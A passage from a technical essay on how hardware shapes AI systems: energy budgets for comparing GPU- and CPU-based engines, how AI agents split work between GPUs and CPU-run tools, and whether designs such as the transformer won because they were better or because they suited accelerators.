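Entrants can also change how fast their chips run. A chip needs less voltage at a lower clock speed, and by the formula given earlier, the energy per operation falls with the square of the voltage. Suppose a 300-watt machine lowers its clock speed by 30% and its voltage by 15%. If all of its power varies with clock speed and voltage, consumption falls to 152 watts, and the machine does 38% more work with 10,000 joules than before. If 100 of the 300 watts are constant, consumption falls only to 201 watts, and the gain is about 4%. An entrant therefore needs to find the best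 clock speed for each machine, which takes some effort but is as legitimate as tuning a program for speed.

Constant power is especially wasteful when a program leaves most of a chip unused. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024) analysed 676 results from SPEC Power, a benchmark that measures a server's electricity use at loads from zero to 100%. In 2006, idle servers drew 70% as much power as they did at full load. This share fell to 16% by 2017, but rose to 26% in 2024. Tröpgen and colleagues could not fully explain the rise, but they suspect that background tasks on the growing number of cores keep waking the processor.

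A single-threaded program on a 64-core server does about 1/64 of the work the server could do, but the server still draws at least 26% of its full power. Each unit of work therefore takes more than 16 times as much energy as it would with every core busy. On an energy budget, a CPU-based system with one thread can waste nearly as much of its chip as a GPU-based system with a batch size of one. The remedy for both is to run many problems at once.

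### What the meters cover

Even with an agreed workload, energy measurements can go wrong because the meters built into chips cover different parts of a machine. Beyer and Wendler's tool reads counters inside the CPU, which generally leave out fans, disks and power-supply losses, and may leave out main memory. NVIDIA's meter reports the power of the whole graphics card, including its memory, so comparing the two readings directly would favour the CPU.

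A meter at the wall socket avoids this. Suppose the CPU in the 300-watt example is in a machine that draws 450 watts in total. The 10,000 joules then last 22 seconds instead of 33. For a GPU-based system, the meter would also count the energy used by the CPU that prepares the GPU's work. The tester should also remove any hardware the system doesn't use, because an idle GPU still draws power.

If a data centre uses an extra 20% of energy to cool every machine, both systems' energy use rises by the same proportion and the comparison doesn't change. It does change if one machine needs a different kind of cooling. Tröpgen and colleagues note that air cooling becomes impractical for processors at around 400 watts, which the latest GPUs far exceed.

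A budget per move also leaves out the energy used before the match. AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours. At 75 watts each, they used 12 billion joules, enough for 1.2 million moves at 10,000 joules each. Spread over the answers of a program that millions of people use, that energy adds little to each one, but for a specialised program that solves a few thousand problems, it could be most of the total. Stockfish's total should also include energy used before the match, since Leela's GPUs produced much of its training data.

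Manufacturing uses energy as well. Benhari and colleagues estimate that making Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer built entirely from CPUs, caused 143,000 tonnes of carbon emissions, while seven years of electricity for it would cause 377,000. Manufacturing therefore accounts for just over a quarter of the total. The manufacturing figure is very approximate because they derived it from data on similar components. The estimate implies that a chip that sits idle most of the day can have a larger carbon footprint than its electricity use suggests, and that replacing hardware every year for better efficiency adds manufacturing emissions.

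### Newer chips and users in a hurry

A more basic objection is that efficiency itself depends on the hardware. In the 2020 forum thread *Leela Chess Zero Makes Mind-Blowing Piece Sacrifice!*, jhellis3 proposed giving both engines an equal power budget. Milos replied that this would mainly favour the chip from the more advanced factory, and that Intel had fallen behind in manufacturing at the time. He added that CPUs with many cores are much more efficient than small ones, so the result would also depend on which CPU the tester picked.

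The SPEC Power data support Milos. Tröpgen and colleagues compared two servers from 2023, one with 350-watt Intel CPUs and the other with 360-watt AMD CPUs. The AMD server did 2.1 times as much work per joule, but was only 1.5 times as fast on a separate floating-point test. Changing CPU brands could therefore double a CPU-based system's performance on the same energy budget. That difference is nearly as large as the one between a top CPU and a B300, which the energy budget was meant to correct.

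An energy budget reduces the influence of hardware but doesn't remove it. Organisers can reduce it further by using chips from the same year and manufacturing generation. They could also test each system on several chips and publish all the results. But the influence of hardware matters to developers deciding which system to build. If accelerators really do become more efficient faster than CPUs, developers who ignore this will make a poor choice.

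In the thread *Does LC0 get hardware advantage?*, one member rejected energy as a measure of hardware, arguing that better hardware is hardware that does things faster, whatever the price or power. He asked whether a GPU or a CPU would be faster at counting all the possible sequences of moves from a position. Brian Richardson answered that somebody had already written a GPU program for this and that the contest was "not even close". But Srdja Matovic had tried to move a conventional chess engine to a GPU and found that it could not outperform CPU engines, so which chip is faster depends on the program.

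Finally, some users care about time more than energy. A driver-assistance system has to recognise a pedestrian within a fraction of a second, however little energy it uses. An energy budget with no deadline would also let an entrant run a chip at its slowest, most efficient speed and take days to finish. The image-recognition contest avoids this by setting both an energy limit and a deadline, and other tasks can use the same rule with different numbers. A mathematician might allow a theorem prover a million joules and a whole night, while a chess player might allow 10,000 joules and half a minute.

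## AI agents that use GPUs and CPUs together

Dividing AI systems into GPU-based and CPU-based ones works well for chess engines but less well for AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as web search or a command line, until it finishes a task. It counts as a GPU-based system because its model needs an accelerator, but most of its tools are ordinary programs that run on CPUs.

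### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that miscounts the days in leap years.

1. A control program on a CPU combines the request with instructions and a list of tools, then converts the text to tokens.
2. A GPU runs the model, which reads all these tokens together and then writes one token at a time. The output is a short command to search the code for "February".
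3. The control program runs the search on a CPU, inside a sandbox that protects the rest of the machine from mistakes.
4. It adds the search results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The GPU normally keeps its intermediate results for the earlier text, so it processes only the new part.
5. The model then asks to read a file, edit it and run the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.

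The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another command. Luo, Li and colleagues recorded 50 coding tasks in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026). Shell commands made up 47% of the tool calls, file reads 25%, text searches 12% and edits 7%.

An agent's model usually processes far more input than it generates output. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes two weeks of traffic on a commercial platform with over 10,000 GPUs. The median model call had 70,000 input tokens and 188 output tokens. When an agent made a series of tool calls on its own, the median time between the starts of consecutive model calls was 8.3 seconds.

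Tool calls also make batching harder. An agent waiting for a tool sends no requests to the GPU, so the server has fewer to combine, as *TwinHash* (2026) points out. If each agent spends 40% of its time on model calls, a server with 100 agents has about 40 requests in progress. The server would need about 700 agents to reach a batch of 281, the B200's machine balance.

Memory may run out first, because the GPU has to store intermediate results for every agent that might return. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that a single session could take up 11 gigabytes of GPU memory this way. At that size, 700 sessions would need 7.7 terabytes.

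### How much of the time goes to tools

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025, originally titled *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*) timed five agents on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had NVIDIA's 72-core Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200.

| Task | Work outside the model | Share of time, RTX Pro 6000 machine | Share of time, H200 machine |
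|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from 115 gigabytes of documents | Searching the documents | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | Computing the molecules' shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarising web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Writing code | Running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Mathematics problems | Mainly calls to an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

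These shares depend heavily on how the researchers set up the agents. None of the models had more than 32 billion weights, and larger models would have spent more time on the GPU. The web agent summarised pages with a conventional CPU program, although it could have used a language model. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which has an interest in showing that CPUs matter.

Chang and colleagues, who have no such connection, tested ten agent applications and also found that tools often take most of the time. In five of the ten, tools and their environments took about as long as the model or longer. They took over 70% of the time in an agent that operates a desktop computer, and 90% in one that does machine-learning research.

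Yang, Liu and colleagues, from Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, combined records from Azure's cloud service with tests of open-source agents. According to Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026), a single task in one test led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. CPUs were mostly idle between short bursts of tool use, while some GPUs were saturated and others were lightly used. Either type of chip could therefore delay a task even though neither was busy on average.

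Agora, a prototype server system, lends idle CPU cores to other programs and places more agents on each GPU. Its developers report that it raised text-generation throughput by 82% and freed about a third of the GPUs. Much of the waste therefore came from scheduling, which better software can improve without new chips.

CPUs slow agents down more when many agents run at once. When Raj and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous coding requests from 64 to 128, model calls took 18% longer on the RTX Pro 6000 and 6% longer on the H200. The agents' commands took 53% longer on the Intel CPU and 94% longer on Grace, because there were more processes than cores. For the web agent on the H200 machine, running at most 64 requests at a time raised throughput by up to 1.7 times under heavy load.

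However, a faster CPU shortens only part of the time that an agent spends outside the model. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed 39 recorded tasks on a high-end Intel desktop chip in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. Raising the chip's clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz reduced the median CPU-side time by a factor of only 1.15 for one agent and 1.34 for eight agents. Amdahl's law implies that about a quarter of that time depended on clock speed with one agent, and just under half with eight.

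Giving a single agent four cores instead of one sped it up by only 3% to 5%, and faster memory made little difference. Adiletta and colleagues did not establish what took up the remaining time. The agent probably spent some of it waiting for disks, networks or other programs, and a better CPU or GPU would not shorten that wait.

### How faster GPUs raise the CPU's share

In Raj and colleagues' tests on the RTX Pro 6000 machine, running commands and programs took 38% of the time on one set of coding tasks. The table applies Amdahl's law to that split, assuming that the other 62% speeds up with the GPU and the CPU work takes as long as before. The 3.7-fold and 14-fold rows use the five-year gains projected earlier for memory bandwidth and 16-bit arithmetic, respectively.

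| Speed of the model | Speed of the whole agent | CPU's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 38% |
| 2.8× | 1.7× | 63% |
| 3.7× | 1.8× | 69% |
| 14× | 2.4× | 90% |
| Instant | 2.6× | 100% |

The second row provides a rough check of the formula. With 128 coding requests, the H200 machine ran the model 2.8 times as fast as the RTX Pro 6000 machine. For that speedup, the formula predicts a CPU share of 63%, close to the highest share that Raj and colleagues measured on the H200 machine, 65%. The agreement is partly luck, because the machines also had different CPUs and the measured shares come from tests without large batches.

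CPUs will improve too. If CPU work speeds up by 10% a year, it would still take most of the time after five years, at 58% with the 3.7-fold GPU gain and 84% with the 14-fold gain.

Larger models and longer reasoning reduce the CPU's share. Luo and colleagues ran a model with 27 billion weights that reasoned at length before acting. Their two GPUs drew about 800 watts when running the model and 150 watts during tool calls. The average was 785 watts, which suggests that tool calls took only a small part of the time. For coding agents, the share of time spent on tools can therefore range from a few percent to about two-thirds.

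### Where the energy goes

Luo and colleagues measured the power draw of a whole server during those coding tasks. The server had two RTX Pro 6000 GPUs and two 48-core Intel CPUs, and used 1,406 watts on average.

| Component | Average power (watts) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 785 | 55.9% |
| CPUs | 333 | 23.7% |
| Main memory | 14 | 1.0% |
| Fans, power conversion and other parts | 274 | 19.5% |

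The CPUs used nearly a quarter of the energy, but tools accounted for only part of that. The CPUs drew about 340 watts even when the same server was only answering chat prompts, without tools, so most of their energy went into keeping two large CPUs running, whatever the agent was doing.

The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the server used when answering many chat requests at once. Mathematics problems, which the server processed one at a time without tools, took 29.8 joules per token. The lack of batching therefore seems to explain a factor of about 32, leaving a factor of two for longer inputs and tool calls. One coding task took 3 million joules, as much as 300 chess moves at the 10,000 joules per move discussed earlier.

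Raj and colleagues subtracted each chip's idle power to try to isolate the energy used for the work itself. On the H200 machine, the CPU's share of the remaining energy was 61% for document search. For coding, it rose from 10–16% with up to eight simultaneous requests to 33% with 128. *KAIROS* (2026), which is about saving power when serving agents, still identifies running the model on GPUs as the main use of power.

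### CPU demand in 2026

Chipmakers and market analysts began to describe agents as a reason to buy more CPUs. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* reports that a CPU shortage led Intel and AMD to raise prices. In March 2026, NVIDIA began selling its Vera CPU separately from its GPUs, and Arm, which had previously licensed designs to other companies, announced the first CPU of its own, the Arm AGI CPU. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, June 2026) also attributes the rise in demand to agents.

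Wondrasek's *How AI Agents Are Reshaping Server CPU Demand and Data Centre Architecture* puts Intel's data-centre revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.1 billion, up 22% from a year earlier. Revenue is an imperfect guide to how many chips were sold when prices are rising, and Intel's customers also buy CPUs for many purposes other than AI agents.

Wondrasek says in *Why AI Agents Are Bringing CPUs Back to the Centre* that data centres used to have one CPU for every four to eight GPUs and are now moving towards equal numbers. Even with equal numbers, each GPU would account for over 80% of the combined cost of itself and its paired CPU, and about 70% to 75% of their combined power use, at the price and power ratios given earlier for top chips.

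The most ambitious forecasts come from companies that sell CPUs or CPU designs. Wondrasek reports Arm's estimate that agents will require 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt of data-centre power, four times the previous figure. The 128-core AMD chips in Stockfish's championship machine draw about 2.8 watts per core, so 120 million such cores would use around 340 megawatts, about a third of the gigawatt. That is physically possible, but it is a larger share of the power than the CPUs had in Luo and colleagues' server, which already had as many CPUs as GPUs.

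AMD claims in its marketing that CPU work takes up 50% to 90% of an agent's running time. That range fits the document-search and chemistry agents above but not the coding agent on the RTX Pro 6000 machine or the mathematics agent. In *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), AMD argues that customers need new racks of CPU servers alongside their GPU racks, because adding a few CPUs to existing GPU servers won't be enough. Separate racks would let customers add capacity for running tools without buying more GPUs, but AMD would also profit from selling them.

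The demand for CPUs is good evidence that CPU work limits some GPU-based systems, but it doesn't show that neural networks are moving to CPUs. AMD says large language models run mainly on GPUs, with CPUs keeping the GPUs busy. Arm says its new chip coordinates the work while accelerators run the models. Agents increase demand for CPUs because people run more models on GPUs, and those models call more tools.

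A language model that writes proofs needs a proof checker, and one that writes code needs compilers and tests. Better models can therefore increase the use of CPU programs that no neural network has replaced. This complicates the idea that GPU-based systems will displace CPU-based ones.

### Moving tools to GPUs

Some tools can run on GPUs too. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) profiled 19 of them on an NVIDIA RTX A5500 GPU and an AMD server CPU. Eleven ran more than five times as fast on the GPU, and four ran at between half and five times their CPU speed. One was less than half as fast on the GPU because moving its data took 97.5% of the GPU time. The other three had no GPU version.

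Many of the tools that gained most are themselves neural networks, such as those that recognise speech or images, while programs that parse documents or call web services gained nothing. Time spent outside the main language model is therefore not always CPU time. In the machine-learning research agent that Chang and colleagues tested, the tools took 90% of the time and over 99% of the estimated cost, largely because the experiments ran on GPUs.

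Document search could also move to the GPU. Raj and colleagues' search program compared each question with every stored document. When many questions arrive together, these comparisons become a large matrix multiplication, which a GPU could do quickly if the index fit in its memory.

In reinforcement learning, batching can make it practical to run the simulator on the GPU. To train the controller of a walking robot, a developer may simulate thousands of copies of the robot. With a CPU simulator, the program repeatedly sends the copies' positions to a neural network on the GPU and brings the chosen movements back. A GPU simulator, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, applies the same physics formulas to all the copies at once, and the data can stay on the GPU. With 4,096 copies, the network also gets a batch of 4,096 inputs at every step.

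This works because every copy runs the same program. Two coding agents may run different tests, with different branches and files, so their work is much harder to combine.

The control program that decides what happens between model calls and tool calls might also run on a GPU, but only on very busy services. In *Ready Cohorts*, Chen (2026) used 851 recorded customer-service sessions to simulate larger numbers of agents. The simulation assumed that using a GPU would be worthwhile for batches of at least 256 matching steps, and that each step could wait up to 50 milliseconds for others to arrive. With 100,000 agents running at once, at most 43% of the steps could join such a batch, and with 10,000 agents none could.

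## How hardware affects which architectures are built

Premise 4 of the growth argument is that researchers build the kinds of system that win comparisons on current hardware. Hardware affects their choice of design directly, because an idea that takes a month to test gets far fewer tests than one that takes a day. Few researchers look up growth rates for chips when choosing a design.

### The hardware lottery

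*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation to train networks to recognise images, but deep networks became widely accepted only decades after backpropagation was invented. Hooker attributes most of the delay to hardware. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, by Hooker's count, another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

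CPUs probably failed mainly because their peak speed was too low. Hooker instead blames the narrow channel that data had to pass through between processor and memory, but the *Omnivore* software described earlier used batching to reach 56% of a CPU's peak speed despite this. Large collections of labelled images also appeared shortly before 2012, so hardware was not the only change.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so researchers often had to use lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker argues that this helped keep rule-based AI popular. But ideas about AI also shaped the software, since John McCarthy designed LISP for AI research.

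Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's programmable computer of 1837, which he never built, partly because he could not make parts that were precise enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas a century later.

Babbage's computer and deep networks were good ideas that succeeded once suitable hardware existed. A case where the worse idea won permanently would be much harder to detect, because nobody would know what the better one could have done. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to work out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

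### Capsule networks

*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) argues that accelerators and their software are holding back new ideas. Its main example comes from Barham and Isard's own work on capsule networks. An ordinary image network represents a feature, such as an eye, by a number for how strongly it is present. A capsule is a group of numbers that can also describe the feature's position and orientation. Capsules for the eyes and nose each predict where the face should be, and the network sends their output to the face capsule if the predictions agree. The designers hoped this would help networks recognise objects from unfamiliar angles.

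These operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Fast accelerator software relies on a small set of hand-tuned kernels, none of which fits a capsule. According to Colyer's 2019 review of the paper, Barham and Isard tried compilers that generate new kernels automatically, but even for an ordinary image operation, an hour's search could leave the code eight times slower than it should have been. One compiler beat hand-written GPU code after about 17 minutes, but a whole network needs many kernels.

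The best solution was to build the capsules from existing kernels. This required copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary, which reduced the arithmetic intensity by a similar factor.

Barham and Isard think this problem discourages research in general. Engineers tune the operations that popular networks use, and researchers avoid operations that nobody has tuned, so engineers have no reason to tune them.

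Researchers can sometimes work around slow kernels. In a Princeton student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used automatically generated kernels to train a capsule network 2.2 times as fast. Capsule networks still did not displace ordinary ones. Slow kernels put them at a disadvantage, but that doesn't mean they would have succeeded with faster kernels.

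### Moving code to another chip

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how well machine-learning code moves between a GPU and a TPU. They selected 63 to 65 functions from each of three popular libraries, including many of the most widely used, and ran each library's own tests on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a TPU v3.

| Library | Functions that passed every test on the GPU | Functions that passed every test on the TPU |
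|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

Functions that worked on both the GPU and the TPU could still be very slow on one of them. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that the researchers could time on both, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. But 56 of 61 JAX functions were faster on the TPU, which Google had designed JAX for. The most popular functions were no more reliable, and 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed at least partly on the TPU.

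The largest slowdowns probably exaggerate the problem. Library tests tend to use small inputs, so fixed overheads such as compiling the function can take up most of the measured time. JAX's results also show that a library can work on both chips if its developers make the effort. The study compares two accelerators, so it doesn't measure how a program that suits neither would perform.

### Why the transformer replaced recurrent networks

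The transformer, which replaced recurrent networks in language processing, is the most important case for premise 4. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced it, argued for it partly on grounds of hardware, saying that the recurrent network's "inherently sequential nature precludes parallelization within training examples".

The transformer relies on attention. For each token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against every token's key by multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the products. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and averages the values using those weights. If the queries form the rows of a matrix Q and the keys form the rows of K, a single matrix multiplication, QKᵀ, computes all the scores.

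Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of n tokens and vectors with d components, ignoring constant factors:

| | Attention | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | n²d | nd² |
| Steps that must run in order | 1 | n |
| Longest path between two tokens | 1 | n |

With vectors of 512 components, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, and about ten times as many for a text of 5,000 tokens.

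Vaswani and colleagues also considered hardware when choosing how to compare a query with a key. An older method, additive attention, used a small neural network. They chose multiplication, which takes a similar number of operations in theory but runs faster because it can use existing, highly optimised matrix code. Plain multiplication is less accurate than additive attention for long vectors, so they divided the scores by the square root of the vector's length.

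The large transformer trained in 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs. It scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training, apparently using a seventh of the recurrent system's arithmetic.

However, the arithmetic totals in the paper actually measure GPU time. Eight GPUs running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion FLOP/s each, close to the P100's peak for 32-bit numbers, would perform 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is the total given for the smaller transformer. If a recurrent network left its GPUs half idle, its total would still include the operations they could have performed in the idle time. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a better design from one that keeps the chip busier.

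The table above suggests that the transformer also succeeded because attention connects distant words directly, which would help on any hardware. In a recurrent network, information from the first of 50 words passes through 49 updates before it is combined with the last word, and each update can lose some of it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the transformer keeps its advantage when speed is ignored. The study compared how much arithmetic transformers and the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. At the computing budgets of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77-fold.

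These figures suggest that the transformer was a better design than the LSTM as well as faster to train. The size of the gain is uncertain, because none of the models had more than 29 million weights. An earlier analysis of 230 published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated the gain at only about sevenfold.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both kinds of network, but found little published research on how to scale LSTMs and said that more tuning might narrow the gap. Thousands of researchers have improved transformers since 2017. If researchers neglected LSTMs because they were slow on GPUs, hardware has affected even a comparison in which both networks do the same amount of arithmetic.

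### Recurrence as matrix multiplication

Recurrent networks have since returned in a form that suits accelerators. One version keeps its state in a matrix S. For each token t, it computes a query q, a key k and a value v, as a transformer does, and then updates the state and produces an output o:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

Substituting the first equation into the second, starting from an empty state, gives

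o_t = (k₁·q_t) v₁ + (k₂·q_t) v₂ + … + (k_t·q_t) v_t.

This is attention without the step that makes the weights sum to 1. The program can therefore compute the same outputs either one token at a time or, as a transformer does, with matrix multiplications over many tokens at once.

In training, it combines the two methods by splitting the text into chunks. If each chunk has 64 tokens and the vectors have 128 components, one matrix multiplication applies the state from earlier chunks to all 64 queries. Two more compare the tokens within the chunk and combine their values, with comparisons to later tokens set to zero. A fourth adds the chunk to the state. A text of 8,192 tokens then needs 128 sequential state updates instead of 8,192. The chunked method needs 50% more arithmetic, about 49,000 multiply-adds per token instead of 33,000, but nearly all of it can run on tensor cores.

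When generating text, the network goes back to processing one token at a time. Its state stays the same size however long the text becomes, while a transformer must store and reread the keys and values of every earlier token.

xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM, has layers of this type, with extra factors that let it forget old information. The original design also had layers that must run strictly in order, but the version with 7 billion weights leaves them out. Recurrence survived, but only the kind that trains well on a GPU.

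*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares xLSTM with transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. xLSTM predicted text more accurately at every computing budget tested. With a 16,000-token prompt, it also took 30% to 50% less time to produce the first token.

The main reason seems to be that xLSTM combines tokens with less arithmetic, which leaves more computation for a larger network. At equal size, the best xLSTM and transformer models were about equally accurate. Three of the five researchers work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM. The researchers tested the models only on text prediction, not on practical tasks, and their transformers followed the 2023 design of Llama 2, which lacks several later improvements.

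Many developers now combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Mishra and colleagues describe one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers as common practice in commercial language models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a hybrid model, which has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, with Olmo 3, a transformer that is otherwise closely comparable. The hybrid learned more from the same amount of text and scored 14.1% higher on a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens.

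*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) proposes that the recurrent layers help work out what information the model needs, and the attention layers look it up in the earlier text.

The success of hybrids undermines the claim that transformers replaced recurrent networks because recurrence was a bad idea. It also supports a weaker version of premise 4, because developers brought recurrence back only after finding a form of it that runs as matrix multiplications.

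### Attention in blocks of 64 tokens

Some designers start from the chip. DeepSeek's researchers did so when they tried to make attention cheaper for long texts. A model writing its 65,536th token would ordinarily read the keys and values of all the earlier ones from memory, although most of them hardly affect the result. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, describe a model that reads only a selection:

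- a summary of each stretch of 32 tokens, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens, which makes about 4,096 summaries
- the 16 most relevant blocks of 64 tokens, or 1,024 tokens
- the latest 512 tokens

The total is equivalent to 5,632 tokens, so the model reads 11.6 times less data. Because memory bandwidth limits how fast the model generates text, Yuan and colleagues expect attention to run about 11.6 times as fast.

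The hardware determined several details. The model selects blocks instead of individual tokens, which avoids scattered reads and makes use of tensor cores. Each layer has 64 parallel attention calculations, called heads, in four groups of 16. The heads in a group share their keys and values, and the design makes them share their choice of blocks as well. If each of the 16 heads chose its own 16 blocks, the chip might have to read 256 blocks for the group instead of 16. Sharing also lets the chip use each key 16 times after fetching it once.

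In training, attention ran up to nine times as fast in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and six times as fast in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. A model with 27 billion weights averaged 0.456 on nine general benchmarks, compared with 0.443 for the same model with full attention.

Yuan and colleagues also chose blocks because neighbouring tokens tend to be similarly relevant, a reason unrelated to hardware. But they rejected selecting individual tokens because it would be slow to train, and did not train a model that way for comparison. Their results therefore can't show whether selecting blocks works better or is only faster.

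The block size may differ from chip to chip. *dit.xpu* (2026), a system for generating images on phones, groups 32 neighbouring image tokens because the phone's matrix unit works on tiles of 32 by 32 numbers. It also fixes the pattern of blocks in advance, because choosing the blocks again at every layer and step would take too long. It computes full attention at regular intervals and uses the result to correct the steps that follow.

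### The bitter lesson

One response to the hardware lottery is that the ability to use cheap computation is a merit, so designs that have it deserve to succeed. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made early progress with programs that had human knowledge built in, but programs that relied on large-scale search or learning eventually outperformed these. He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to design for the amount they have today.

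On this view, a researcher who chooses a design because it suits next year's GPUs is making a sensible prediction. But Sutton contrasts computation with human knowledge, not parallel with sequential computation. Stockfish follows his advice while running on a CPU, because it combines search with a learned evaluation. An LSTM is also a general learning method, with no more built-in grammar than a transformer.

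Sutton also treats all computation as having a single falling price, but the growth rates given earlier range from about 3.5% a year for a single CPU thread to 68.7% for 16-bit arithmetic on the top GPUs. His argument favours methods that can use whichever kind of computation is getting cheaper fastest, and which kind that is depends partly on what chipmakers decide to build.

Hooker doubted in 2020 that making neural networks ever larger would keep producing worthwhile gains, noting that nearly doubling the weights of one image network had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. Language models have improved greatly with scale since then, so that doubt has not held up well. She also noted that a human brain uses about as much power as an electric shaver. This shows that intelligence can run on much less energy, but it does not show that today's chips prevent researchers from finding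 a more efficient design.

### Chips that follow algorithms

Another objection to premise 4 is that it reverses the direction of influence. NVIDIA added tensor cores in 2017, after deep networks had already become popular. The transformer can't owe its early success to tensor cores, because Vaswani and colleagues trained it on P100 GPUs, which didn't have them.

Chipmakers have also responded to work that is hard to batch. Google's TPU 8i, its chip for running models, has a machine balance (the ratio of compute to memory bandwidth) roughly 40% lower than the TPU 8t's.

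Groq, an American chip company, went much further by keeping a model's weights in fast memory on the chip. Its first chip could read 80 terabytes per second from this memory, ten times the B200's bandwidth, and had a peak of 188 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Its machine balance was therefore about 2, so even a batch of two or three inputs could keep its arithmetic units busy. But each chip held only 230 megabytes, so a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would need at least 31 of them.

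These chips show that demand can change hardware, but the demand came from language models that already had many users. According to Hooker, developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. The chip then has to stay useful for more than three years to repay its cost. Chipmakers therefore prefer to design for networks that are already popular, which does little to help an idea that needs a different chip before it can become popular.

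Hooker predicted that the next few generations of chips would get better at handling shorter number formats and unstructured sparsity, since researchers widely agreed that both were useful. Chipmakers did adopt shorter formats, down to 4 bits. But GPUs have become less suitable for the scattered zeros of unstructured sparsity, as the earlier comparison of the V100 and B200 showed. Researchers' agreement was not enough to bring better support for unstructured sparsity, because it conflicted with the large matrix multiplications that tensor cores perform.

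Defenders of current practice also argue that people will find workarounds for strong ideas that don't suit the hardware. They point to dynamic batching for tree-structured networks, parallel scans for recurrent networks, and NNUE for alpha-beta search. These are good examples, but they cover only ideas that somebody cared enough about to adapt, so they can't show whether other good ideas were abandoned.

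### Telling a better idea from a better-suited one

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing one condition at a time.

| Test | If the winning design is the better idea | If it only suits the hardware better |
|---|---|---|
| Give both designs the same arithmetic and the same amount of tuning | It still wins | Its lead disappears |
| Run both on a different kind of chip | It wins there too | The ranking changes |
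| Write equally good kernels for its rival | It stays ahead | The rival catches up |

The neural network in the theorem prover ENIGMA fails the second test because it beat the basic decision trees only when it ran on GPUs. The transformer passes the first test against the old LSTM but, on the evidence from Beck and colleagues, fails it against xLSTM. So the transformer dominated all recurrent networks for a long time partly because researchers were slow to find a recurrent design that trains well on GPUs.

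None of the tests is perfectly neutral. Counting arithmetic operations leaves out the time and energy used to move data, so it can make a design with scattered memory access look more efficient than it is. Tuning two designs equally is difficult when one has had years of attention and the other almost none.

Small experiments can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the scale of training, and warned that some designs might look worse than existing ones when small but better when large. Researchers would have to run expensive tests of such a design before they had any sign that it was worth it. The runs in the xLSTM study took 3.2 × 10²³ operations in total, or about 225,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $560,000, which is more than most researchers can spend on a design that nobody uses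 yet.
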